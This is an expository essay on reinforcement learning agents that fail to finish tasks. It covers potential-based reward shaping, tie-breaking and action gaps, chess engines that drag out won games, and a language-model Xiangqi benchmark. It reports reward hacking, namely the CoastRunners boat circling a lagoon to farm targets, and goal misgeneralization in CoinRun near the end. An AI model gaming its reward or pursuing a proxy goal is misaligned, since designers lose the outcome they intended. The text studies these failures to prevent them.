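OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar loop in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people think the aim is to finish the race quickly, but players score by hitting targets along the route, and the game doesn't directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI's agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. Although it kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, it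 scored on average 20 per cent more than human players, and more than is possible by completing the course in the normal way.

OpenAI published scores but no value estimates. The scores are enough to show that overestimation isn't needed to explain the behavior, because the agent did receive more reward in the lagoon. A perfect critic trained on the same score would also have ranked the loop above finishing, except perhaps with heavy discounting.

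DeepMind (2020) uses the boat as an example of shaping that changed the optimal policy. In OpenAI's account, the targets were the game's own scoring system, not an addition to an existing reward for finishing. OpenAI had assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race. Safe shaping preserves the optimal policy of the original reward, so if that reward includes nothing for finishing, the designer has to add that first.

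### Paying for a change in potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which intermediate rewards are safe. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s), a number for each state that says how promising it is, such as minus the distance to the goal. On a step from s to s′, the agent receives an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Potential-based shaping rewards the agent for moving to a state with a sufficiently higher potential Φ and penalizes it for moving back. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* contrasts this with direct shaping, which gives the current value of Φ as a reward at every step. In the one-state example with γ = 0.99, suppose Φ is 0.5 in the state beside the goal. Direct shaping gives a reward of 0.5 for every wait, so waiting forever has a discounted return of 50. Potential-based shaping gives 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.005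 for every wait.

To see why the method is safe, add up the extra rewards over an episode that visits states s₀, s₁, …, s_T:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})].

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁), and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁). In the same way, the potential of every state between the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The sum therefore collapses to

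γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The total shaping reward doesn't depend on which states the agent visits between s₀ and s_T. If the potential at the end is zero, shaping lowers the return of every policy from s₀ by the same amount, Φ(s₀), so the policies keep their order. The same is true of an episode that never ends, provided that γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, because γᵀΦ(s_T) then approaches zero as T grows. So the correct value of every action in a state s falls by Φ(s), and the finishing margin doesn't change.

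Ng and colleagues also show that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other added reward may lead to a suboptimal policy. They trace several well-known shaping failures to rewards without this form. The bicycle reward lacks it because it rewarded the agent for approaching the goal but didn't penalize it for moving away.

A loop that returns to s after n steps earns a total shaping reward of (γⁿ − 1)Φ(s). This is zero without discounting. With discounting, it is a small loss if Φ(s) is positive and a small gain if Φ(s) is negative, as it is when the potential is minus the distance to the goal. The gain doesn't make waiting better than finishing. With γ = 0.99 and Φ = −5 beside the goal, for example, each wait earns 0.05, but finishing now earns 1 + 5 = 6, while waiting once and then finishing is worth 0.05 + 0.99 × 6 = 5.99. The 0.05 only makes up for receiving the 5 one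 step later.

### The potential of an ending

The term γᵀΦ(s_T) depends on the agent's actions, which determine where and when the episode ends. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows that this term can change which policy is best, and that setting Φ(s_T) to zero prevents this.

In the one-state example, the potential of the state beside the goal cancels out of the finishing margin, so a terminal potential has the same effect as a nonzero value after the episode ends. With R = 1, c = 0 and γ = 0.99, a terminal potential of 5 raises the margin from 0.01 to about 0.06. A terminal potential of −5 makes finishing worth 3.95 less than waiting forever.

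A positive terminal potential rewards any ending with a high potential, including a failure near the goal. In an example from Grześ, one ending brings a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while another brings no reward and has a potential of 1,000. The shaped rewards for entering them are 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ, so the ending with no reward ranks higher whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1.

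Grześ had earlier suggested leaving out the shaping reward on the last step. The 2017 paper explains that this fails because differences in potential between the states just before the endings can distort the choice in the same way. In the one-state example, leaving out the last shaping reward is equivalent to setting the terminal potential to Φ(s)/γ. With Φ = −5 beside the goal, finishing earns a reward of only 1, but each wait still earns 0.05, so waiting forever is worth 5.

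Grześ writes that Ng and colleagues dealt with shaping rewards for actions taken from a goal state, which never occur if the episode stops there. They did not discuss the goal's own potential, which counts on the step into the goal. This potential would cause no problem if the goal were an absorbing state. An agent that stays forever in a state with potential e receives a shaping reward of −(1−γ)e at every step. The discounted sum of these rewards is −e, which cancels the potential the agent received on arrival. The error arises when the program stops the episode before the agent receives these negative rewards. Similarly, a constant reward offset does harm only because it stops when the episode ends.

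Grześ finds one exception: when there is no discounting, all goals may share the same nonzero potential. His proof assumes that every policy eventually reaches a goal. An agent that can wait forever avoids the goal's potential, so if R = 1 and that potential is −2, waiting forever would again be better than finishing.

Grześ also applies the zero rule to time limits, so the potential is zero at whatever state the agent occupies when an episode runs out of steps. This is correct if the learning target counts nothing after the cut-off. But Pardo and colleagues recommend bootstrapping at the cut-off when the time limit isn't part of the task. The learned value of the last state then already has that state's potential subtracted from it, so using zero in the shaping reward makes the target too low by γΦ(s′). With Φ(s′) = 5 and γ = 0.99, the error is 4.95 at every cut-off. If the potential is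 negative, the target is too high, which makes running out of time look attractive. The programmer should therefore set the potential to zero only where the target includes no future value.

### How a correct reward misleads a partly trained agent

The proof concerns exact values, but an agent that is still learning can rank waiting above finishing for a long time, even with a suitable reward and correct shaping.

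In the one-state example, let the potential be 5 beside the goal and 0 at the end. Finishing pays 1 − 5 = −4. Waiting pays 0.99 × 5 − 5 = −0.05. The exact value of waiting once and then finishing is −0.05 + 0.99 × (−4) = −4.01, so finishing leads by 0.01, as it did before shaping. But the agent doesn't know these values at first. Suppose that both estimates start at zero, and that each sweep moves both all the way to their targets. After one sweep, finishing has its correct value of −4 and waiting stands at only −0.05. After n sweeps, waiting stands at

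−5 + 5 × 0.99ⁿ,

which first falls below −4 at n = 161. The table shows these estimates alongside those of an agent that receives no shaping rewards and starts with both estimates at 5.

| Sweeps | Shaped: finish | Shaped: wait | Unshaped, start at 5: finish | Unshaped, start at 5: wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | −4 | −0.05 | 1 | 4.95 |
| 50 | −4 | −1.98 | 1 | 3.02 |
| 100 | −4 | −3.17 | 1 | 1.83 |
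| 160 | −4 | −3.999 | 1 | 1.001 |
| 161 | −4 | −4.009 | 1 | 0.991 |

A greedy agent that tries finishing once will then wait 161 times before it finishes again. The delay grows slowly with the potential. If Φ is greater than R, the number of waits is about ln(Φ/R)/(1−γ), so with a potential of 100 the agent waits 459 times. The discount factor has a larger effect, and at γ = 0.999 the agent waits 1,609 times with a potential of 5.

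If Φ is below R, this delay does not occur. With Φ = 0.5, the shaped reward is 0.5 for finishing and −0.005 for waiting, so the estimates rank finishing above waiting as soon as the agent has tried finishing.

Negative potentials mislead the agent earlier in learning. With Φ = −5, waiting gives a reward of 0.05 from the start. If a greedy agent has never finished, its estimate for waiting rises above zero, while its estimate for finishing stays at zero because it never tries that action. A single random attempt would reveal that finishing is worth 6 and correct the ranking, but an agent with many actions and little random exploration may take a long time to try it.

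### Shaping as a set of starting values

The two halves of the table differ by exactly 5 in every row. Wiewiora (2003) proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that this always happens. The proof concerns two Q-learning agents that store their values in tables and go through the same experiences. One receives shaping rewards and starts from estimates Q₀(s, a). The other receives none and starts from Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). Every update changes both agents' estimates by the same amount.

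The proof compares the two updates. For the shaped agent, the gap between the target and the current estimate is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

The other agent's estimates are higher by the potential of the state. Its target therefore contains an extra γΦ(s′) and its current estimate an extra Φ(s), so the gap between target and estimate is the same for both agents. Since the gaps match at the first update, they match at all later ones. Within any state, the two agents' estimates differ by the same constant for every action, so greedy selection picks the same action for both. The usual ways of adding random exploration also give both agents the same action probabilities.

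The delay of 161 sweeps is therefore the same fault as an inflated starting estimate, since the reward is right but the value of waiting is temporarily wrong. The error fades when the values are stored in a table, but it may not fade with a neural network, for the reasons that apply to any overestimate in a loop. The equivalence also no longer holds exactly with a network, because updating one state changes the values of others.

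Wiewiora warns that a badly chosen potential can slow learning. In tasks where the agent must reach a goal, starting values that are too low can make the time to find it grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. In deterministic environments, high starting values keep that time polynomial. But once the agent has found the goal, high starting values make it overvalue the alternatives to finishing until it has tried them often enough. In the one-state example with Φ = 5, starting values between −5 and −4, which correspond to values between 0 and 1 without shaping, avoid both problems. An agent that starts with these values soon tries finishing, whichever action it takes first, and ranks it higher from then on.

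### Shifting the potential to suit the starting values

The starting values of a neural network are hard to set precisely, so Müller and Kudenko (2025) adjust the potential instead in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. If every estimate starts at Q₀, the first update for a step that continues the episode raises its estimate only if the shaped reward exceeds (1−γ)Q₀. Steps towards the goal should meet this condition, and steps away from it should not.

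To arrange this, they add b/(γ−1) to the potential of every state except terminal ones. This adds b to the reward of each step that continues the episode. They choose

b = (1−γ)Q₀ − r,

where r is the task's usual reward per step. The effect is that of a constant reward offset with the correct adjustment at the end. They point out that Sun and colleagues, who used such offsets to influence exploration, left out that adjustment.

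Müller and Kudenko also derive limits on the potential of states next to an ending. For a reward of 1 at the goal, 0 elsewhere and Q₀ = 0, the potential must lie between 0 and 1. A potential of 5 breaks the upper limit, so the first attempt at finishing lowers the estimated value of finishing. For other values of Q₀, their formula for endings compares the shaped reward with (1−γ)Q₀, but it should use Q₀ because nothing follows an ending. They stress that the incentive to end in a goal state has to come from the original reward, because potential-based shaping can't create one.

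They first tested starting values on a grid of 25 by 25 squares, using the exact optimal values as the potential. Even with this ideal guidance, agents that started at −1 or 1 did not converge within 100,000 steps. An agent that started at zero converged quickly but took longer to settle, and a starting value very close to zero worked best. (The paper prints this value as 0.01, but its reasoning calls for a number slightly below zero.)

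A second set of tests on a grid used γ = 0.95 and a potential based on the distance to the goal. With a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, the agent learned the best route within 250,000 steps only if b matched the starting values. With a reward of −1 per step, matching also helped, but agents either learned very quickly or failed completely. The shift needed for matching lowers the potential of every ordinary state by about 20, so any step into a state with zero potential adds about 20 to the reward. Following Grześ's rule, Müller and Kudenko also gave zero potential to the state in which an episode ran out of time. Some agents then kept moving in and out of a square where an earlier episode had been cut off. Keeping the ordinary potential in the cut-off state and bootstrapping from it should remove this bonus, but they did not test this.

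They also trained deep Q-networks on two standard tasks with γ = 0.99. In Cart Pole, the agent earns 1 for every step it keeps a pole upright. Shifts of zero or below sped up learning, but with any positive shift the agent's performance stayed close to zero. This is probably because a shift of 1 lowers ordinary potentials by 100, which adds 100 to the reward for dropping the pole. Keeping the pole up is still worth more in total, but the agent learns that value over many updates, whereas it receives the reward for falling at once.

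In Mountain Car, the agent must drive a car up a hill and receives −1 per step until it gets there. Only shifts of 0 and 1 led to reliable success, and 1 worked best. The episode ends in success, so a large early reward for ending it encourages the agent to reach the goal. Unlike on the grid, the agent did not get stuck at cut-off states.

### How the remedies compare

The remedies are easiest to compare on a small loop. The agent stands next to a goal worth 1. It can either finish or step back and then forward again. The forward step earns a shaping reward of 0.1. The table gives the returns for γ = 0.99.

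| Reward scheme | Finish now | Loop once, then finish | Loop forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 for every forward step | 1 | 1.079 | 4.97 |
| 0.1 once, already collected | 1 | 0.980 | 0 |
| 0.1 for every forward step, minus 0.05 for every step | 0.95 | 0.931 | −0.02 |
| Potential of 0.5 beside the goal, 0.4 one step back, 0 at the end | 0.5 | 0.480 | −0.5 |
| Largest discounted reward instead of the sum | 1 | 0.980 | 0.099 |

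One-time bonuses are simple and can do only limited harm because they run out. The agent may still make a detour to collect one, and a bonus of 0.1 makes up for about nine extra steps on the way to a goal worth 1. The agent's state also has to record which bonuses it has collected. Otherwise, the same position has a single estimated value whether or not a bonus remains there, and the agent may return after the bonus is gone. In CoastRunners, rewarding each target only once would make the lagoon loop worthless after the first lap, but the agent would still need a reward for crossing the finish line.

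A per-step penalty has to outweigh the reward from the most rewarding loop in the task. In this example, the penalty must be at least about 0.04 per step, but a designer who knew which loops were rewarding could remove their rewards directly. A large penalty can also make failing early better for the agent than continuing.

Potential-based shaping with a zero terminal potential removes the profit from every loop, even those the designer hasn't found. It also preserves the original finishing margin, however small. The table leaves out matched starting values because they don't change any return. They only shorten the time the agent's estimates are in the wrong order, so they would not have helped with the bicycle or the boat.

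Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt (2024), in *To the Max*, change the objective itself. Their agent maximises the largest discounted reward in an episode,

max(r₁, γr₂, γ²r₃, …),

so repeated small rewards no longer add up. In the one-state example, finishing is worth R, and waiting once before finishing is worth the larger of c and γR. Finishing leads as long as c is below R. With summed rewards, it leads only if c is below (1−γ)R, a limit a hundred times lower at γ = 0.99. The lead itself is never more than (1−γ)R, so this objective doesn't widen a narrow margin.

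The new objective also reduces bootstrapping. If the immediate reward is at least as large as anything the agent expects later, the target is just the immediate reward. Veviurko and colleagues tested this on a chain of five states, with a reward of 1 for entering the last state and a smaller reward for entering the middle one. To imitate tasks in which the agent rarely reaches the goal, they randomly skipped up to 90 per cent of the updates for steps into the last state. When they skipped many updates, the agent that maximised the largest reward found the best policy significantly faster than the one that maximised the sum.

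Simply replacing the sum in the Q-learning target with a maximum goes wrong when outcomes are random. Suppose two plans both start with a reward of 6. The first plan then brings 12 or 0 with equal probability, and the second brings 9 or 7 with equal probability. Without discounting, the largest reward averages 9 under the first plan and 8 under the second. The simple rule averages the second reward before taking the maximum, so it values the plans at 6 and 8 and ranks the worse plan higher. Veviurko and colleagues correct this by adding the largest reward so far to the agent's state, divided by γ for each step since the agent received it.

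As they point out, an agent that remembers its largest reward has no incentive to stay where it earned that reward. It may also have no incentive to leave. If it has just collected 0.5 and γ is 0.99, a goal worth 1 that is 69 or more steps away adds nothing, because discounting reduces its reward to less than 0.5.

The main experiments used a simulated maze and two tasks in which a robot arm moves a puck to a target. In the maze, one type of reward depended on the true path length to the goal, and the agent received it only in every second, third or fourth cell along the path. Agents that maximised the largest reward solved the maze at every spacing. As the spacing grew, standard agents tended to settle in a cell with an intermediate reward. In the robot tasks, the standard algorithm failed completely, while the version that maximised the largest reward learned to reach the target. All of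 these environments keep running after the agent reaches the goal, so the standard agents could have kept collecting the highest reward there. Their failure was therefore not caused by the zero value after an ending.

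## When finishing now and finishing later are worth almost the same

An agent can fail to finish even when its reward contains no profitable loop and all its value estimates are right. This happens when delay does not reduce the return. Finishing now and finishing later then have the same value, so comparing values gives the agent no reason to finish now.

### Exact ties

In the one-state example without discounting (γ = 1) and with no reward for waiting, finishing is worth R. Waiting is also worth R, because the agent can still finish on the next step. A greedy agent has to break the tie by some other rule. If it takes the first action on its list and waiting comes first, it waits at every step and never collects R.

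The value of waiting is correct because it is the return the agent would get by waiting now and acting as well as possible afterwards. An agent that always breaks the tie in favour of waiting never finishes the task, so its actual return is 0.

Breaking ties at random works well in this example, where the agent waits only once on average, but it works badly in larger tasks. In a maze with no discounting and a reward of 1 at the exit and 0 elsewhere, every position from which the agent can reach the exit has a value of 1. Steps towards the exit and away from it tie everywhere, so the agent can't use the exact values to choose a route. In a corridor of 50 squares, an agent that breaks these ties at random needs about 2,500 steps on average to get from the closed end to the exit.

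### Policies that never terminate

Stochastic shortest-path theory deals with this problem. Here an agent has to reach a destination at the lowest expected total cost, without discounting, and its moves may have random outcomes. (A cost is a reward with the sign reversed.) Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, in *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (1991), call a policy proper if it reaches the destination with probability one from every starting state, and improper otherwise. They assume two things:

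- at least one proper policy exists;
- every improper policy has an infinite cost from at least one starting state.

If moves have certain outcomes, the second condition means that every loop must have a positive total cost. (They add a technical condition that always holds when the number of actions is finite.)

Under these conditions, they prove that the optimal costs are the only solution of Bellman's equation, which sets the value of each state equal to the best available sum of immediate reward and next value. They also prove that a policy is optimal exactly when it is greedy with respect to those costs. An improper policy has infinite cost from some state, so it can't be optimal. A greedy agent with exact values therefore always reaches the destination, however it breaks ties.

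Problems in which waiting has no cost violate the second condition. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis mention one class of them, optimal stopping problems, in which the agent incurs no cost until it stops. Never stopping is a bad policy there, but its cost is zero instead of infinite, so their results no longer hold.

Bertsekas and Yu (2013), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problems Under Weak Conditions*, analyse what goes wrong, using the same one-state example. Translated into rewards, with nothing for waiting, Bellman's equation becomes

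V = max(V, R).

The correct value V = R solves this equation, but so does every larger number. Repeated updates that start at or below R reach R, while an estimate that starts above R stays there, like any inflated loop at γ = 1. If finishing carries a penalty, waiting forever is best, with a return of 0, but the standard algorithms can make the opposite mistake and stop at the lower value of finishing.

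Bertsekas and Yu look for the best policy among the proper ones only. Their proofs perturb the problem slightly so that improper policies have infinite cost, which distinguishes them from proper ones. Adding any positive cost δ to every step has this effect, and in the one-state example it makes finishing better than continuing by δ. Discounting also breaks the tie, in favor of finishing by (1−γ)R.

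### How small the lead can get

The action gap is the difference in value between the best action in a state and the second best. When finishing is the best action, the action gap equals the finishing margin.

Suppose finishing is worth 0.01 more than waiting, and the estimates of the two values have independent errors spread evenly between −0.05 and 0.05. Waiting then ranks first about 40 per cent of the time. If the gap were 0.1, waiting would never rank first. How much reward the agent loses depends on whether the errors change between visits. If they are redrawn on every visit, the agent waits 0.7 times on average and loses less than one per cent of the reward. If they stay fixed, the agent waits forever in about 40 per cent of such states.

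Shorter time steps shrink the gap, because each wait takes less time. The table shows an agent that discounts by one per cent per second and can finish at any moment for a reward of 1.

| Decisions per second | Discount factor per step | Action gap | Loss from never finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 1 |

A designer could keep the gap at 0.01 by leaving γ at 0.99 for the faster agent. But at 100 decisions per second, a reward ten seconds away would retain only about 0.004 per cent of its value, so distant goals would hardly affect the agent's choices.

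Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing the Action Gap*, encountered this difficulty in Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle task. Their agent made a decision every hundredth of a second and had to ride to a goal one kilometre away, which usually took 50,000 steps or more. They stored values on a coarse grid. Each cell covered a tenth of a full turn in the direction to the goal, while a single step typically changed that direction by less than 1/2000 of a turn. With the standard learning target, the first policies from training circled the goal forever.

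In Randløv and Alstrøm's experiment, the reward explained the circling. Bellemare and colleagues eliminated circling much sooner by changing only the learning target, so the reward can't be the whole explanation in their case.

### Learning targets that widen the gap

Bellemare and colleagues' first new target drops the assumption that the agent takes a second-best action only once. An agent that mistakenly ranks such an action first will take it again the next time it visits the state. So when an action leads straight back to the same state, the new target uses the value of that action instead of the highest value in that state.

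In the one-state example, this change makes the value of waiting equal to the value of waiting forever, c/(1−γ). With R = 1, c = 0 and γ = 0.99, the estimate for waiting settles at 0 instead of 0.99. Finishing keeps its correct value of 1, so the gap between the two grows from 0.01 to 1. Bellemare and colleagues prove that the change never makes a suboptimal action optimal.

The change does nothing for an agent that steps back from the goal and then forward again, since neither step leads straight back to the same state. It helped the bicycle because the grid treated many successive positions as the same state. For tasks without such a grid, Bellemare and colleagues turn to a version of advantage learning, a method that Baird proposed in 1999. Its target is the ordinary target minus

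α · (V(s) − Q(s, a)),

where V(s) is the highest estimate in the state and α is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. The best action loses nothing, and every other action loses a share of its current distance from the best. Once the estimates settle, each gap is 1/(1−α) times its original size, so α = 0.9 turns a gap of 0.01 into 0.1.

A larger gap doesn't necessarily make the ranking more reliable, because the subtraction also magnifies errors. An error that recurs in every target grows by the same factor as the gap. Errors that are independent from one update to the next partly cancel, so with α = 0.9 and full updates they grow by a factor of about 2.3, while the gap grows by a factor of 10. Advantage learning should therefore help more against noise than against errors that recur because the network systematically confuses two states. It also lowers the value of whichever action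 currently ranks second, so if waiting ranks first, it can push the value of finishing down for a while. Bellemare and colleagues prove that this cannot continue indefinitely if the agent represents its values exactly, which a neural network does not.

Tests of advantage learning on 60 Atari games changed only the update rule of a deep Q-network. In the main test, the game replaced the agent's chosen action with the previous one a quarter of the time. The value of α was chosen on five games, and each game had ten trials. Advantage learning scored significantly better than the standard rule on 37 games and worse on one. A variant that also favours repeating the previous action did better on 35 and worse on one. The median improvement was modest, at 8.4 per cent for advantage learning and 9.1 per cent for the variant.

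In a recorded game of Space Invaders, the new rules gave much larger action gaps and lower, more realistic values. Bellemare and colleagues suspect that the wider gaps reduce maximization bias, which is worst when actions have similar values. These results show that wider gaps help greedy agents in general, but like other Atari scores, they are weak evidence about finishing a task.

### ChessBench: when every win looks the same

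A chess-playing network is the clearest example of an agent that passes over a quick win because a slower one has the same value. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained networks to play without looking ahead. They collected 10 million games from Lichess, a chess website, and used Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine, to estimate the value of every legal move in every position. Their data set, ChessBench, contains about 15 billion of these action values, each expressed as a win percentage. A network learns to predict the percentage for a given position and move, then plays the move with the highest prediction.

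The network learned this Q-function through supervised learning on labels that Stockfish had already produced. No target contained the network's own estimates, so bootstrapping did not cause the failure.

When Stockfish finds a forced mate, it reports the number of moves to mate instead of a score. Ruoss and colleagues converted all such reports to a 100 per cent chance of winning, so a mate in 3 gets the same label as a mate in 30. They also divided the scale into 128 equal bins and trained the network to predict the right bin. The top bin starts at 99.2 per cent, which by their conversion formula corresponds to a lead of about 13 pawns. All moves that preserve a larger lead fall into this bin, whether or not they make progress. Finer bins would separate some of these moves, but not the forced mates, because their labels are identical.

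In one game against a human, a network with 9 million parameters could force mate in 3 with a knight check. It played a different knight check that forced mate in 5. That move also wins, but only if the network follows it up correctly. The network has no record of its previous moves and may switch plans on the next turn, so the mate in 5 may not become a mate in 4.

Ruoss and colleagues report that their agent sometimes played almost at random in overwhelmingly won positions. It could then draw or lose, because small chances of a mistake add up over a longer game. They do not say how often this happened. If each move had a 0.5 per cent chance of throwing away the win, the agent would have a 22 per cent chance of doing so over 50 unnecessary moves.

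The network also couldn't detect when a move would draw the game by repeating a position for the third time, because its input describes only the current position. Ruoss and colleagues handled this separately by setting the value of any such move to 50 per cent. The agent still couldn't plan ahead to avoid being forced into a repetition.

To stop the aimless play, the researchers checked whether the five best moves all had predicted values above 99 per cent. If they did, and Stockfish confirmed it, the agent played the move that Stockfish ranked highest among the five. This fix leaves the learned values unchanged and uses Stockfish to choose the move, since Stockfish searches ahead and counts the moves to mate.

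The labels of 100 per cent for a mate in 3 and a mate in 5 are both correct if Stockfish plays the rest of the game, because it is certain to win from either position. They are slightly too high for a network that may make a mistake before mating, and the label for the mate in 5 is probably further off.

### Leela Chess Zero: slow wins that are still wins

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero, learns by playing against itself. Its network suggests moves and estimates the likely result, and a tree search uses both to look ahead. A win counts the same however long it takes, and Leela became known for dragging out won endgames.

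Oliver Brausch, who wrote the chess program OliThink, posted an extreme example in May 2020 in *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?*, a forum thread with earlier posts by corres and Blass (2018). By his account, Leela had a winning position against Stockfish from move 40. From move 123, Stockfish had only its king left. Leela promoted its last pawn to a rook instead of a queen, let Stockfish take its knight on move 143, and delivered checkmate on move 192.

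That was its 49th move after the last capture. Under the fifty-move rule, a player can claim a draw once both sides have made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Brausch remarked that Leela gave pieces away for nothing and played properly only when this limit came near. One game and one user's impression are weak evidence, but an agent with exact values and no discounting could behave this way. Waiting doesn't lower its expected return until there is barely enough time left to force mate. At that point, finishing is worth more than waiting by the full value of the win.

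Brausch used version 0.24.1. Six days before his game, Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020) announced support for a "moves left head", an extra network output that predicts how much longer the game will last. The developers hoped it would steer the search towards shorter wins and reduce "shuffling", and that using it in training games would teach the network to make progress even without help from the search.

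According to *Engine parameters*, a page of Leela Chess Zero's documentation, this prediction has no effect on the search by default unless a position's score is above 0.80 or below −0.80, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. This threshold keeps the search from favoring faster wins while the result is still in doubt. Beyond those limits, the search adds a bonus of up to 0.03 for a shorter win or a longer loss. The bonus can decide between moves that are almost equal, but it is too small to make Leela choose a clearly worse move.

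In the forum thread *Lc0 Game Length*, brianr writes that the new output tends to reduce Leela's "trolling" in endgames but does not appear to make it stronger. If that is right, Leela still won most of the games it dragged out, and the extra moves did little harm besides taking time.

Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, measured how often Leela spoils a result. They compared its moves with endgame tablebases, which list the outcome of perfect play for every position with few pieces. They tested about 20.7 million positions with three or four pieces and counted a move as a mistake only if it changed the outcome, for example from a win to a draw. A strong network choosing moves without search made about 47,600 mistakes. With a search of 400 simulated continuations per move, it made 714, or about one in 29,000 positions. None of these 714 mistakes occurred in three-piece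 positions, which include king and rook against king, the ending that took 49 moves in Brausch's game.

A move counts as correct by this measure if it keeps the win, even if it takes Leela further from mate. An agent could therefore make only correct moves until the fifty-move rule turned the win into a draw. Haque and colleagues' result rules out frequent blunders in these endings, but it leaves open how often Leela delays a win like this.

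Leela probably lost fewer wins to delay than the ChessBench agent because Leela searches ahead and its input includes earlier positions. Ruoss and colleagues built the ChessBench agent without search and without earlier positions in its input.

### XiangqiBench: won positions lost for other reasons

A player can fail to win a won position for reasons other than a near-tie in value between finishing now and finishing later. In *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game*, Chai, Peng and Xiong (2026) tested 12 large language models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, on XiangqiBench, a set of 119 Chinese chess endgames. In each endgame, the model moved first against a strong engine and could force checkmate. In the main setting, the models saw the board and the legal moves after every turn and could try out sequences of moves on a copy of the board.

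They played the engine's preferred first move in 26.1 per cent of these games but won only 13.9 per cent of the games that began with it. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, winning 22.1 per cent of its games. It won 46 of the positions at least once in three attempts, but only 7 all three times.

Most of the lost games were short, whereas models drifting between equally good wins should have produced long ones. In the main setting, 77.8 per cent of failures ended before the model could have given mate. Of all 8,568 games, including those in a second setting with less information, only 76 reached the limit of 40 single moves, and 138 ended by repetition.

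The positions explain much of this. In 106 of the 119, the defender could have forced mate if it had been their turn, so a single wasted move could lose the game. Waiting was therefore worth far less than finishing in those positions, but the models missed the defender's threats.

Chai and colleagues offer two explanations, which they present as interpretations, not established causes. One is that a language model chooses each move from patterns it learned mostly in pre-training, without checking the move against the best reply, so errors accumulate over a long line. The other is that the model has to supply the opponent's replies itself on the practice board. When a model tried out a legal line and then played the line's first move, the real defender answered differently in about half of the cases. The practice board still seemed to help. On positions that GPT-5.5 had already won at least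 once, its success rate fell from 39.7 to 25.4 per cent without the board, although that test also removed two commands the model hardly used.

### Ways to break a tie

Discounting and step costs both penalize delay, but their effects differ when the goal is far away. In the table, an agent can either step towards a goal worth 1 or step away and come back later. The middle columns show how much more stepping towards the goal is worth than stepping away.

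| Remedy | Lead, 1 step from goal | Lead, 100 steps from goal | Lead, 500 steps from goal | Value of going to the goal from 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99, no step cost | 0.020 | 0.007 | 0.0001 | 0.007 |
| Step cost of 0.01, γ = 1 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 | −4 |
| Step cost of 0.001, γ = 1 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.5 |

Discounting never makes the value of reaching the goal negative, but the lead it gives to finishing sooner shrinks toward zero far from the goal. A step cost gives the same lead at every distance, but it can make the agent give up. If giving up returns 0 and the goal reward R is 1, a cost of 0.01 per step makes the agent give up whenever the goal is more than 100 steps away. The designer therefore has to keep the cost below R divided by the length of the longest route the agent should be willing to take. For long tasks, this may again leave a lead too small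 for a learned value function to detect.

Predicting the time to finish separately avoids this compromise. Like Leela, the agent compares values first and uses the predicted time only when the values are nearly equal. A two-step difference in predicted time stays the same size however long the task is and however close γ is to 1. The designer has to decide what counts as nearly equal, and the prediction has to be reasonably accurate. Ruoss and colleagues already had the labels to train such a prediction for forced mates, because Stockfish had reported the number of moves to mate.

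Search helps an agent confirm that it has a win, which probably affects whether it wins more than how quickly. Search alone doesn't break ties. If it finds a mate in 3 and a mate in 5 and scores both as 1, the agent needs another rule to prefer the shorter one. Leela, for example, was already using search when it took 192 moves to beat Stockfish.

An agent can also commit to a plan. Suppose it remembers a way to finish in five steps and switches only to plans with fewer steps left. The number of remaining steps then falls with every move, so the agent finishes in at most five, even if all the plans have equal value. Against an opponent, the plan has to cover every reply. The agent must commit to a complete plan for finishing, because an agent that merely tends to repeat its last action may also keep waiting.

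## When the learned goal is not the intended one

An agent may fail to finish its task because it learned to pursue something that merely accompanied the reward in training. This can happen even if the designer has removed every loop that yields extra reward and broken every near-tie. In new surroundings, where that thing and the reward no longer occur together, the agent can run past the object that would complete its task.

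### Four things that can disagree

The designer's goal, the reward function, the critic's values and the policy's behaviour are separate, and each of the last three can differ from the one before it. The simple video game CoinRun can illustrate every mismatch. The player starts at the left end of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and touches a coin, which ends the level. Suppose the designer wants the agent to collect the coin, and the coin usually lies against a wall at the right end.

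- The reward doesn't match the goal if it pays the agent for reaching the wall. The agent then has no reason to collect a coin that lies elsewhere.
- The critic doesn't match the reward if the reward is for the coin, but the critic gives high values to positions near the wall whether or not a coin is there.
- The policy doesn't match the critic if the critic's values are highest at the wall, but the policy keeps moving right when it could stay there.

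The reward for reaching the wall is hypothetical, though CoastRunners had a real mismatch between goal and reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which the mismatches involving the critic and the policy both occurred in a real agent whose reward matched the goal.

### Running past the coin

Langosco and colleagues trained their agents with PPO on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps, with γ = 0.999. The only reward was 10 for the coin. The training levels differed in many ways, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. In the test levels, the coin was at a random reachable place.

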